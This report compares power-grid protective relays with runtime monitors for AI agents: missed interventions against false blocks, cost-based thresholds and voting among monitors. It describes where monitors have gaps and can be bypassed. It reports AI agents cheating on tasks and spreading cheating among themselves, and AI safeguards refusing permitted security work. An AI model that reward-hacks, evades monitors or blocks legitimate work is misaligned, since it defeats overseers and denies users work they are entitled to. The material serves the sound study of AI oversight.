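# Balancing missed interventions against false blocks in real-time oversight of AI

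## The two errors of protective relays and of AI monitors

A runtime monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that evaluates an AI system's outputs or actions while the system is in use. Companies use these monitors on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending data) because agents can do irreversible damage. A monitor that can stop an agent can err by letting a harmful action through (a missed intervention) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block). Making the monitor stricter generally reduces missed interventions but increases false blocks.

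Engineers who protect power grids also have to balance missed interventions against false ones. A protective relay monitors current and voltage and orders a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault, meaning a short circuit or similar abnormal condition that protection must disconnect. If the relay isn't sensitive enough, a fault can wreck equipment, but if it is too sensitive, it disconnects healthy lines. According to *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009), the problem is as old as electrical distribution, and utilities alternate between the two errors. After a relay fails to trip, the utility makes it more sensitive. Some years later the line trips needlessly, and the utility is tempted to undo the change. Applying the engineers' methods to AI monitors rests on an analogy and is not established practice.

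### How a relay clears a fault

A grid consists of separable elements: generators, transformers, transmission lines, and the buses (heavy conductors in a substation) where lines meet. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a textbook chapter from the 1950s, describes the basic layout. Engineers give each element its own zone of protection and place circuit breakers at its connections, so that the breakers can disconnect it from the rest of the grid. A fault inside a zone should open all of that zone's breakers and no others.

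Current and voltage transformers supply the relay with scaled-down copies of the current and voltage on the element, which the relay compares with its settings. It can detect a short circuit from the current's size, direction and phase angle (how far its wave is shifted against the voltage), and from how long the disturbance lasts and how fast it grows. If the result indicates a fault in the zone, the relay completes a control circuit, and the substation's battery energises the trip coil, an electromagnet that releases the breaker. The breaker's contacts then part and interrupt the current. This relay-triggered opening is called a trip. On many lines the breaker closes again automatically soon afterwards, because some faults, such as lightning flashovers, disappear once the power is off.

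Any link in that chain can fail, so engineers add back-up relays behind the primary ones. Both normally start to operate when a fault occurs, but the back-up relays have a time delay and reset without tripping anything if the primary relays clear the fault. If the back-up relays do trip, they disconnect a larger piece of the grid. Engineers call for the same pattern elsewhere. The general term for it in this report is a graded scheme, in which mild, local or fast responses come first, and stronger, wider or slower ones follow if the first are not enough.

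Back-up relays are worth little if whatever disables the primary relays also disables them. This is called a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. GE Vernova therefore recommends putting back-up relays in a different substation, though the same text describes sharing a tripping battery as a way to save money at minor risk.

Drawing the zones also means choosing between the two errors. Engineers overlap neighbouring zones because a fault in a gap between them would open no breakers. As a result, a fault in the overlap opens more breakers than necessary.

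### Dependability, security and "misoperation"

Protection engineers divide a relay's reliability into dependability and security. *Reliability Considerations of Multifunction Protection* defines dependability as the degree of certainty that protection acts when it should, and security as the degree of certainty that it does not act when it should not. Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the same paper, experienced engineers do not consider perfection in both a realistic goal, and it would be too expensive even if it were.

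They can, however, choose which error a design is more likely to make when, for example, a communication channel fails. Relays at the two ends of a transmission line often exchange signals before either one trips. In one common design (directional comparison blocking), a relay that detects a fault ahead of it trips unless the far end signals it to hold. If the channel is dead, no such signal arrives, and the relay may trip for a fault on some other line. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, class this design as biased towards dependability, since the breakers can still operate without the channel. In a second design (permissive overreaching transfer trip), the relay needs permission from the far end for a fast trip, so a dead channel prevents it.

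Designers of AI oversight face the same decision about what happens when a monitor crashes or does not respond. A fail-open system lets the agent's actions proceed, while a fail-closed system blocks them. These terms are the opposite of electrical usage, in which a closed breaker lets current through.

In grid statistics, the official term "misoperation" covers both errors. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, lists six categories: failure to trip, slow trip and unnecessary trip, each either during a fault or in some other condition, such as a power swing. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), a yearly review by one of the regional reliability bodies, uses the same broad definition. A falling misoperation rate may therefore be very weak evidence about failures to trip,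 particularly since unnecessary trips are by far the most commonly reported category, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*.

NERC also assesses all of an element's protection together, so if one relay fails and another on the same element operates correctly, no misoperation has occurred. A slow trip counts as a misoperation only if the delay caused another element's protection to operate. Anyone who measures AI monitors similarly has to decide whether a miss rate describes a single monitor or all the safeguards that could have stopped the harm.

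### An unnecessary trip: Massachusetts, 11 January 2008

At 13:32 that day, lightning caused a fault on E157, a 115 kV line. The line correctly tripped at both ends and reclosed. At the same moment, the Millbury end of line 313, a 345 kV line between the Millbury and Wachusett substations, also tripped, although the fault was not on that line. Pond and colleagues work out why from the relays' records.

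Line 313 used the permissive design with an addition called echo logic. The plain permissive design requires the relays at both ends to detect a fault in the direction of the line. If one end has only a weak source of current behind it, the relay there may miss a real fault. With echo logic, an end that detects nothing sends the other end's permission straight back, so the strong end can trip. To keep faults on other lines from triggering the echo, each end also has a reverse-looking element, which detects faults behind that end and stops the echo.

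The two lines run along the same right of way, close enough for current in one to induce current in the other. During the E157 fault, the forward-looking element at Millbury measured just above its pickup level (the value at which it operates), so Millbury sent permission to Wachusett. The ground current at Wachusett was large enough to stop the echo, but the part of the relay that determines direction barely reached the point of operating and then dropped back, even at its most sensitive setting. The echo was therefore not stopped, and Millbury received its own permission back, tripped, and then reclosed.

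Afterwards the utility, National Grid, turned off echo logic on line 313 and on seven other lines in the area. This increased security but reduced dependability somewhat, because where one end of a line is weak, a fault may now persist until back-up protection clears it. Pond and colleagues also describe less drastic remedies. One is to permit an echo only when the voltage has also dropped. Another is to make the reverse-looking element clearly more sensitive than the forward-looking one, since the root cause at Wachusett and Millbury was a race between the two.

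### A fault not cleared in time: Florida, 26 February 2008

The Florida disturbance six weeks later shows the opposite error, though it did not involve a wrong setting. The account comes from *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009), which settled the case between the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the utility, Florida Power and Light. An engineer had gone to the Flagami substation in Miami to test a switch that had given trouble a few days before. He disabled both the primary protection and the local back-up, and the equipment ran live for about 37 minutes without either. The dispatcher in the control room did not understand that any protection was off, and the engineer never told him that the back-up was disabled.

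The dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request. Its internal contacts had fused shut, and an indicator that should have shown a loss of insulating gas had also failed. An arc formed, spread to neighbouring equipment and became a short circuit across all three phases.

With the local protection off, relays at the far ends of the lines feeding the substation had to clear the fault, which took about 1.7 seconds. FRCC (2008), the final report of Florida's regional reliability council, found that nine of these remote ends tripped on their slower second-zone settings. Three did not trip at all, because the flows on the lines kept changing as other lines dropped out, and relays still further away had to take over. Pond and colleagues expect dependable bus protection to issue a trip signal in less than one cycle of the alternating current, which is a sixtieth of a second in the United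 States, whereas the Florida fault lasted about a hundred cycles.

In that time voltages in the south-east of the state fell steeply. Generators near Miami sped up because they could no longer deliver their power, then slowed again once the fault was gone. The resulting swing in frequency triggered systems that automatically disconnected customers as far away as the centre of the state. The grid lost 22 transmission lines, 4,300 MW of generation and 3,650 MW of customer demand. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power, and FERC reports that all firm customers had it back within three hours.

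According to FRCC, all the protection on the lines that finally isolated the fault operated as designed. The root cause was that one person had removed both local layers of protection, and the council found too few procedures for approving or overseeing such a step. In effect, this was a common-mode failure with a human cause. It shows that a missed trip does not always mean a relay should have been more sensitive.

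### What an AI monitor receives, and when

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an auto mode in which a runtime monitor approves or denies the agent's actions, so the user does not have to answer a prompt for each one. The monitor is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a research preview in March 2026. It became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans on 14 August, a week after Anthropic announced the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

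Anthropic deliberately limits the information the classifier receives. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an original design in which the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands that the agent is about to run. By August 2026 Anthropic had added some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the repository's current state. The developers remove the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. They also remove the contents of files and web pages because attackers can plant instructions there. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Relays have a similar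 limitation. The one at Millbury had readings from its own end of line 313 and a signal from Wachusett, but no direct information about E157.

Many actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches pass automatically because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder pass because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the folder go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. Gaps in coverage are dangerous, as they are between protection zones on the grid. Many users have standing rules that allow broad classes of commands, such as any Python command, and these would let the commands most capable of damage skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends such rules, though Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

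Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and act when the score exceeds a threshold, which corresponds roughly to a relay's pickup level. Auto mode's first check gives only a yes or a no, but its instruction to lean towards blocking has a similar effect. Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions on which the monitor fails to intervene. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks. These rates alone don't determine how many of the monitor's blocks were justified, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful.

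Auto mode's classifier is a blocking monitor, which judges an action before the agent carries it out and can prevent it. An after-the-fact monitor reviews actions afterward. Anthropic also gives an example of this kind of review, in which a model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, on accounts whose owners had opted in to such use of their data. The model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Such a review can uncover what a blocking monitor missed. It can still limit the damage if it fits within the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the point when its effect can no longer be undone. After that, it resembles a relay that detects a fault but trips too late to prevent the outage.

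### The counterparts

| On the grid | In AI oversight | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Runtime monitor | The classifier |
| Circuit breaker | Whatever withholds or halts the action | The part of Claude Code that refuses to run a denied command |
| Fault | Harmful action | Deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to "clean up old branches" |
| Protected zone | The actions that the monitor checks | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project |
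| Failure to trip | Missed intervention | Allowing a forced overwrite of a code branch because the user said "clean up the PR" |
| Unnecessary trip | False block | Denying a command that the user plainly asked for |

Some rows fit better than others, and the breaker's row fits well. NERC leaves the breaker's mechanism out of its definition of a protection system, so a jammed breaker does not count against the relay. It makes sense to draw a similar distinction for AI monitors, separating a classifier's wrong verdict from a right verdict that the surrounding software failed to enforce.

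Relays and monitors differ most in what counts as a fault. A short circuit is a physical condition, whereas deleting a branch may be harmful or harmless depending on what the user meant to allow. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous operation but accepted something the user had said as consent, even though it didn't cover that operation.

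Flagami also has a counterpart that is not in the table. Claude Code users can start a session in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, so the classifier's settings have no effect. Anthropic said in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions began in this mode.

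## Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

The right threshold for a monitor depends on how much harm a missed intervention and a false block each cause. Decision theory gives a simple rule for setting it, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the numbers the rule requires.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a monitor examines an action and estimates the probability p that it is harmful. Let C_block be the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a missed intervention, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting the action through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

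p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

or, rearranged,

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the monitor should block any action that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold drops to 1%, and the monitor should block even actions that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either error.

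The rule assumes that p is a real probability, meaning that about 5% of actions rated at 5% turn out to be harmful. A raw suspicion score may not meet this condition. The rule also assumes that a block prevents the harm. If it does so only some of the time, blocking has less benefit and the threshold should be higher.

The probability p depends both on how common harmful actions are and on what the monitor has noticed about this one. Bayes' theorem separates the two. Let b be the base rate, and let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the monitor's evidence turns up with harmful actions than with harmless ones. Then

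p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b)

and the rule becomes: block when

L > (C_block / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b.

If a miss is as bad as 99 false blocks and the base rate is 1 in 100, L only has to exceed 1, so any evidence that points towards harm is enough to justify blocking. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, with the same relative harm from each error, L has to exceed 101, so the monitor needs evidence about a hundred times as strong. A developer who tunes a monitor on test data in which half the actions are attacks may therefore end up with one that is far too strict for ordinary use.

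### A worked example

A hypothetical company's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day. Its monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%, and a miss again costs as much as 99 false blocks.

| Per day, on average | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 0.9 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 99 | 100 |
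| Share of blocks that are justified | 48% | 0.9% |
| Cost without a monitor (in false blocks) | 9,900 | 99 |
| Cost with the monitor (in false blocks) | 1,089 | 110 |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. It makes about the same number of false blocks in each because nearly all the actions are harmless. But at the lower base rate there are hardly any harmful actions to catch, so the share of justified blocks falls from almost half to less than one in a hundred. For half the blocks to be justified at the lower base rate, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 with no increase in misses.

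At the lower base rate, the company would do slightly better with no monitor. This monitor stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so a block has a likelihood ratio of 90, below the 101 needed to justify blocking. But a low share of justified blocks isn't enough reason to switch a monitor off. If a miss cost as much as 1,000 false blocks, the required ratio would be about 10, and the monitor would be well worth keeping even though more than 99% of its blocks would be wrong.

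The company can lower its costs further if the monitor gives a graded score with an adjustable threshold. Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold produces the error rates above. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the threshold that minimizes cost is somewhat lower than that one. It stops 3.6% of harmless actions, misses 3.6% of harmful ones, and reduces the daily cost from 1,089 to about 705. At 1 in 10,000, the threshold that minimizes cost is much higher. It stops only 0.1% of harmless actions but misses 30% of harmful ones, for a cost of about 40.

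### Fixing the false-block rate instead

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed an approach that needs neither costs nor a base rate. The operator picks the highest false-block rate it will tolerate, then finds the rule within that limit that has the fewest misses. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule is again to block when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off, so the two approaches differ only in how the operator sets the cut-off.

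This approach is attractive for AI monitors because an operator can measure false blocks fairly easily but may have only a vague idea of how often its agents do harm. It also fits cases where something other than cost sets the limit, such as the number of alerts staff can read in a day.

However, a fixed false-block rate implies that a miss is some number of times as bad as a false block, and that number changes with the base rate. In the bell-curve example, a limit of 1% is the best choice at a base rate of 1 in 100 only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false block. At 1 in 10,000, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad. An operator that keeps the limit while its agents become safer is accepting more and more false blocks for each harmful action it prevents. That may be what it wants, but it should calculate the implied ratio and check.

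### How the grid prices the two errors

Utilities and regulators have had to compare the two errors explicitly. NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* grew out of cases where the misoperation rate alone poorly reflected how well a utility's protection was performing. The score is a weighted average of the kind of error (40%), the voltage (30%), the equipment affected (20%) and the cause (10%). For the kind of error, failing to trip or tripping slowly during a fault counts as 1. An unnecessary trip counts as 0.667 during a fault and 0.333 when there is no fault.

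On this scale, a failure to trip during a fault is 1.5 to 3 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. The formula's other factors narrow the gap. The unnecessary trip of the 345 kV line 313 in Massachusetts would score about 0.74, counting its cause as a settings or logic error. A failure to trip during a fault on the same line, from the same kind of cause, would score 0.87.

Putting these factors into the expected-cost rule would be a mistake, because they rank errors and don't measure losses. They would give a threshold of 40% during a fault and 25% otherwise, but NERC adapted them from existing regional calculations to track trends and compare companies of similar size. Still, a fairly low ratio may be reasonable for the grid, because back-up relays usually clear a fault that the primary relays miss, and the average failure to trip does far less damage than the Florida blackout did. An AI agent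 with only one monitor has no such backup, so its operator should probably assume a much higher ratio.

The factor for an unnecessary trip also doubles when a fault is nearby, probably because the grid is already losing the faulted element and can less easily run without another. The harm from a false block on an agent can depend on timing too, because stopping a database migration halfway is worse than stopping it before it starts.

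A statistic that ignores how much harm each error does can be misleading, as recent figures from the western US grid illustrate. The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the regional reliability body, lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations for the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failed or slow trips during a fault, which WECC noted was more than in a typical quarter. WECC considers these more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer and remote protection has to clear it. The indicator for the quarter was still green because the overall rate was favourable.

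Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010), in *Line Protection*, cite a study of every relay operation at one utility over 18 months. Among more than 1,400 operations there were 79 misoperations, and false trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one. A relay has far more opportunities to trip needlessly, during every fault on a neighbouring line and all the hours of normal operation, than to miss a fault in its own zone. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the utility considered a failure to trip five times as bad as a false trip. The same imbalance in opportunities produced the many false blocks in the right-hand column of the worked example.

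Grid operators also differ in how they rank the errors. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, the guidelines of the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, put equal emphasis on dependability and security (in the protection sense).

### What a false block costs in AI use

The immediate harm from a false block is lost work. The agent stops or tries a different route, and the user has to find out what happened, rephrase the request and run it again. Some false blocks do much more harm, particularly in computer security, where defenders and attackers make similar requests.

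In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the software engineer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's cyber safeguards stopped the work. He could apply for an exemption from the safeguards, but he says that meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

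Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that the engineer finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit security research on systems that one owns or operates. If the engineer's account is accurate, this was a false block by the company's own rules. It is a single account, and the engineer didn't say which Claude model he was using.

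Delay does more harm during a live attack because the intruder keeps working while the defender tries to get past a safeguard. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for the security group Cisco Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper incident response by causing such delays. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, reported a case in which Claude refused to read another agent's code during an incident investigation. It makes little difference to the investigator whether a separate monitor blocks the request or the model refuses it.

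The least visible harm from false blocks occurs when people respond by avoiding the monitor, as the engineer did when he changed models. Others can switch it off, as Claude Code's bypass mode allows, though it is unclear how many people use that mode because of false blocks.

This cost can easily exceed the others. If 1 in 100 actions at the invented company is harmful, and one false block in 100 leads a user to disable the monitor for the next 1,000 actions, ten harmful actions will go unmonitored. The monitor would have caught nine of them. At a cost of 99 per miss, spread over 100 false blocks, this raises the cost of each false block from 1 to almost 10. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 9%. An operator that counts only lost minutes will therefore set its monitor too strictly, and may end up with less protection than a more lenient setting would give.

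A better monitor can reduce false blocks without requiring the operator to accept more missed interventions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If that is right, and the mix of requests was the same, at least 55% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

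### What a miss costs

The cost of a miss varies far more than the cost of a false block. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of misbehaving AI agents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled them by severity:

| Severity | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 38.1% |
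| Significant: real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 0.7% |

Nobody has verified these reports, and people presumably post about an agent's mistakes more readily when the damage is memorable, so the true share of severe cases may be lower. But even a small share can account for most of the average harm. If a minor incident does as much harm as 10 false blocks, a significant one as much as 100 and a severe one as much as 10,000, the 3.4% of incidents that are severe account for about 94% of the expected harm from a miss.

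Actions differ so much in the damage they could do that a single threshold for all of them makes little sense. With the same invented figures, an action that could do only minor damage should be blocked when the probability of harm exceeds about 9%, while one that could do severe damage should be blocked above 0.01%. Auto mode makes this distinction crudely by letting file reads through unchecked and sending shell commands to the classifier.

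### A reset and an alert need different thresholds

How much each error matters also depends on what the monitor does when it detects something. For example, in *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for AI agents. They reduced the agents' logs to sequences of steps such as "search", "edit" and "execute", and recorded which steps follow which. One warning sign of a failing run is its cycle rate, which measures how much the agent goes round in loops. On SWE-agent, a dataset of coding agents trying to fix reported software problems, they measured how well different cycle-rate thresholds identified runs that went on to fail.

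| Cycle-rate threshold | Share of flagged runs that failed | Share of failing runs flagged | Share of successful runs flagged (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | about 72% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | about 37% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | about 10% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the highest threshold for automatically resetting the agent and the lowest for alerting a human operator. The expected-cost rule gives the same ordering, because a needless reset discards good work, while a needless alert takes someone only a moment to check. Suppose the cost is 4 units for leaving a failing run alone, 1 for a needless alert and 36 for a needless reset. An alert is then worthwhile once the probability of failure exceeds 20%, but a reset only above 90%.

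These numbers are less impressive than they look because 84.3% of runs in this dataset fail. A monitor that flagged every run would be right 84.3% of the time, almost as often as the lowest threshold. The last column of the table, which is derived from that failure rate, implies that the alert threshold flags most of the runs that would have succeeded. An alert at that threshold multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.2. If just 1 run in 100 failed, about 1.2% of the alerts would be correct, and the people receiving them would soon stop reading them.

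The perfect result at 0.957 also rests on few cases. Only about 63 of the roughly 400 held-out runs succeeded, so the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5% even though none of them triggered a false alarm. On another set of coding tasks, SWE-smith, a similar rule did no better than chance. It flagged every failing run but was right only 16% of the time. These results also concern task failure, which is much more common than harm and usually much less serious. The study therefore supports using different thresholds for different responses, but its specific values shouldn't carry over to a safety monitor.

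### Base rates differ between models

An operator that changes the model behind its agents may also change the base rate by a lot. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

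The table combines these rates with the monitor from the worked example, which misses 10% of harmful cases and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Each run counts as a single decision.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of blocks justified | Cheating among approved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 42% | 0.08% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 89% | 0.9% |
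| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 95% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% | 15% |

With GPT-6.2 Astra, more than half of the blocks would be false, but an approved run would almost certainly be clean. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly every block would be justified, but about one in seven approved runs would involve cheating. If a miss were as bad as 99 false blocks, the expected-cost rule would mean stopping even the approved runs of the bottom three models. Changing the threshold would then help little, and the operator would need a better monitor or a better-behaved model.

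The confidence intervals on these rates are wide. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking of neighbouring models may therefore be noise, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is not.

The base rate also depends on the task and on how hard the auditors look. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found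 cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. NIST's figure is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's is a share of successful runs only, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Instructions also mattered, as the strictest anti-cheating prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. An operator therefore can't simply copy a base rate from a benchmark into the formula for its own agents.

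Even for one model on one task, the base rate can change within hours. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The odds of cheating were 38 times higher in the first group, so when a neighbour is known to have cheated, a monitor should act on evidence 38 times weaker than it would otherwise need. Blocking the first cheat may not bring the rate back down, because 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

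## Combining monitors in sequence, in parallel and by vote

An operator who lacks a better monitor can combine several imperfect ones. Depending on the rule for combining their verdicts, the operator may get fewer misses, fewer false blocks, or both. These gains depend on the monitors making mistakes on different actions, but language models often make mistakes on the same ones.

### The arithmetic for independent monitors

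Suppose that every monitor has the same miss rate m and the same false-block rate f, and that their errors are independent, so one monitor's error on an action doesn't make another's more likely.

If the system blocks an action only when two monitors both flag it, a false block requires a false alarm from both, which has probability f². But a harmful action gets through unless both monitors catch it, so the miss rate rises to 1 − (1 − m)². The same rule applies when a second monitor rechecks what the first has flagged.

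If either of two monitors can block on its own, the miss rate falls to m² and the false-block rate rises to 1 − (1 − f)².

With three monitors, the system can block an action when at least two flag it. A harmful action then gets through if exactly two monitors miss it, which has probability 3m²(1 − m), or if all three do, which has probability m³. The miss rate is the sum, 3m² − 2m³, and the false-block rate is likewise 3f² − 2f³.

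The table gives these values for a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured for auto mode in March 2026.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 17% | 0.4% |
| Both of two must flag | 31.1% | 0.0016% |
| Either of two may block | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Two out of three must flag | 7.7% | 0.005% |

With two monitors, the operator can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, much as it does by moving a threshold. Voting reduces both, but it makes false blocks more than 80 times rarer and only halves misses. It works only if each monitor is right more often than wrong. If the monitors miss more than half of some kind of harmful action, a vote among them misses even more of it.

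Under the expected-cost rule, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, voting is the best choice when a miss is between about 1.4 and 1,650 times as bad as a false block. Above that range it is better to let either of two monitors block, and below it to require both to flag.

### Duplicated and voting relays

Electric utilities combine protective relays in the same ways. In *Using Fault Tree Analysis to Evaluate Protection Scheme Redundancy* (2010), Sandoval, Ventura Santana and colleagues explain that when there are two sets of relays, either set can normally trip the breaker, because engineers assume that clearing a fault late is more dangerous than disconnecting a healthy element. That assumption has become weaker as grids run closer to their limits, and needless trips have started or worsened several large blackouts. Some schemes that protect a wide area, where a needless trip could be devastating,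 therefore use two-out-of-three voting.

Schweitzer and colleagues estimated how much each arrangement improves protection of a transmission line. Their method, fault tree analysis, starts from an unwanted event, such as protection failing to clear a fault within six cycles, and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The analyst adds the failures' probabilities if any one of them is enough to cause the event (an OR gate) and multiplies them if several must happen together (an AND gate). Failures to trip and unnecessary trips need separate trees, because nearly any kind of breakage can stop a relay from tripping but only a few kinds cause an unnecessary trip. The study has 22 trees for each error.

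The basic scheme has two relays at each end of the line. One uses the permissive design, in which the two ends exchange signals over a channel, and the other works without the channel. Both depend on the same battery and instrument transformers, which supply the current and voltage readings. The dual-redundant scheme has two complete permissive schemes with separate batteries, channels and instrument transformers, and either can trip the line. The voting scheme has three, and two must agree before the line trips.

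The table's first column of figures shows unavailability, the share of time in which the protection could not clear a fault fast enough. The conversions in brackets are calculated from the study's figures.

| Scheme | Unavailability, in millionths | Unnecessary trips per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,562 (22 hours a year) | 23,318 (one in 43 years) |
| Dual-redundant | 168 (1.5 hours) | 27,052 (one in 37 years) |
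| Voting, nothing shared | 160 (1.4 hours) | 916 (one in 1,100 years) |
| Dual-redundant, with common-mode failures | 1,178 (10 hours) | 28,102 (one in 36 years) |
| Voting, with common-mode failures | 1,170 (10 hours) | 1,966 (one in 510 years) |
| Voting, two schemes share battery, channel and instrument transformers | 1,464 (13 hours) | 10,182 (one in 98 years) |

Duplication raised dependability because both schemes would have to be out of order at once. At each end of the line, one scheme is unavailable for 1,969 millionths of the time and the other for 2,219. Multiplying these fractions gives about 4 millionths of the time when both are unavailable. Almost all the remaining unavailability comes from the breaker, whose contacts may fail to interrupt the current even when every relay works, so a third scheme hardly improves on two. Similarly, in AI oversight, adding monitors does not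 help when software fails to enforce their verdicts.

Duplication made unnecessary trips more frequent because each scheme can trip the line by itself, so their rates of unnecessary trips add up. The increase is only 16% here because the basic scheme already has two relays at each end, either of which can trip the line. Voting cuts the rate of unnecessary trips to about one-thirtieth of the dual-redundant scheme's, since two relays have to err at the same time. The true gain may be larger, because the AND gates multiply yearly failure rates, which in effect counts two false trip signals in the same year as simultaneous.

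Common-mode failures cancel most of the dependability gained from redundancy. Schweitzer and colleagues assumed that errors common to all the schemes make the protection unavailable for another 505 millionths of the time at each end, more than a hundred times the 4 millionths from independent failures. Wrong settings or faulty designs account for all but 5 of the 505 millionths, and hardware or firmware accounts for the rest. A third scheme doesn't help, because the same wrong setting goes into all three.

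Shared parts do similar damage. If two of the three voting schemes share an instrument transformer and it fails, the third scheme is outvoted and the fault stays on the line. A failure in a shared part can also produce two false votes, enough to cause an unnecessary trip. With battery, channel and instrument transformers all shared, the voting scheme trips needlessly 11 times as often as when nothing is shared. It is also unavailable almost nine times as much as the dual-redundant scheme, but it still does better than the basic scheme on both kinds of error.

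Separate parts are also expensive. The study's estimates of about $21,000 for the basic scheme and about $50,000 for the voting scheme assume that the batteries, instrument transformers and channels already exist. Similarly, a company can run the same AI monitor three times for little money, but independent evidence may be hard to get.

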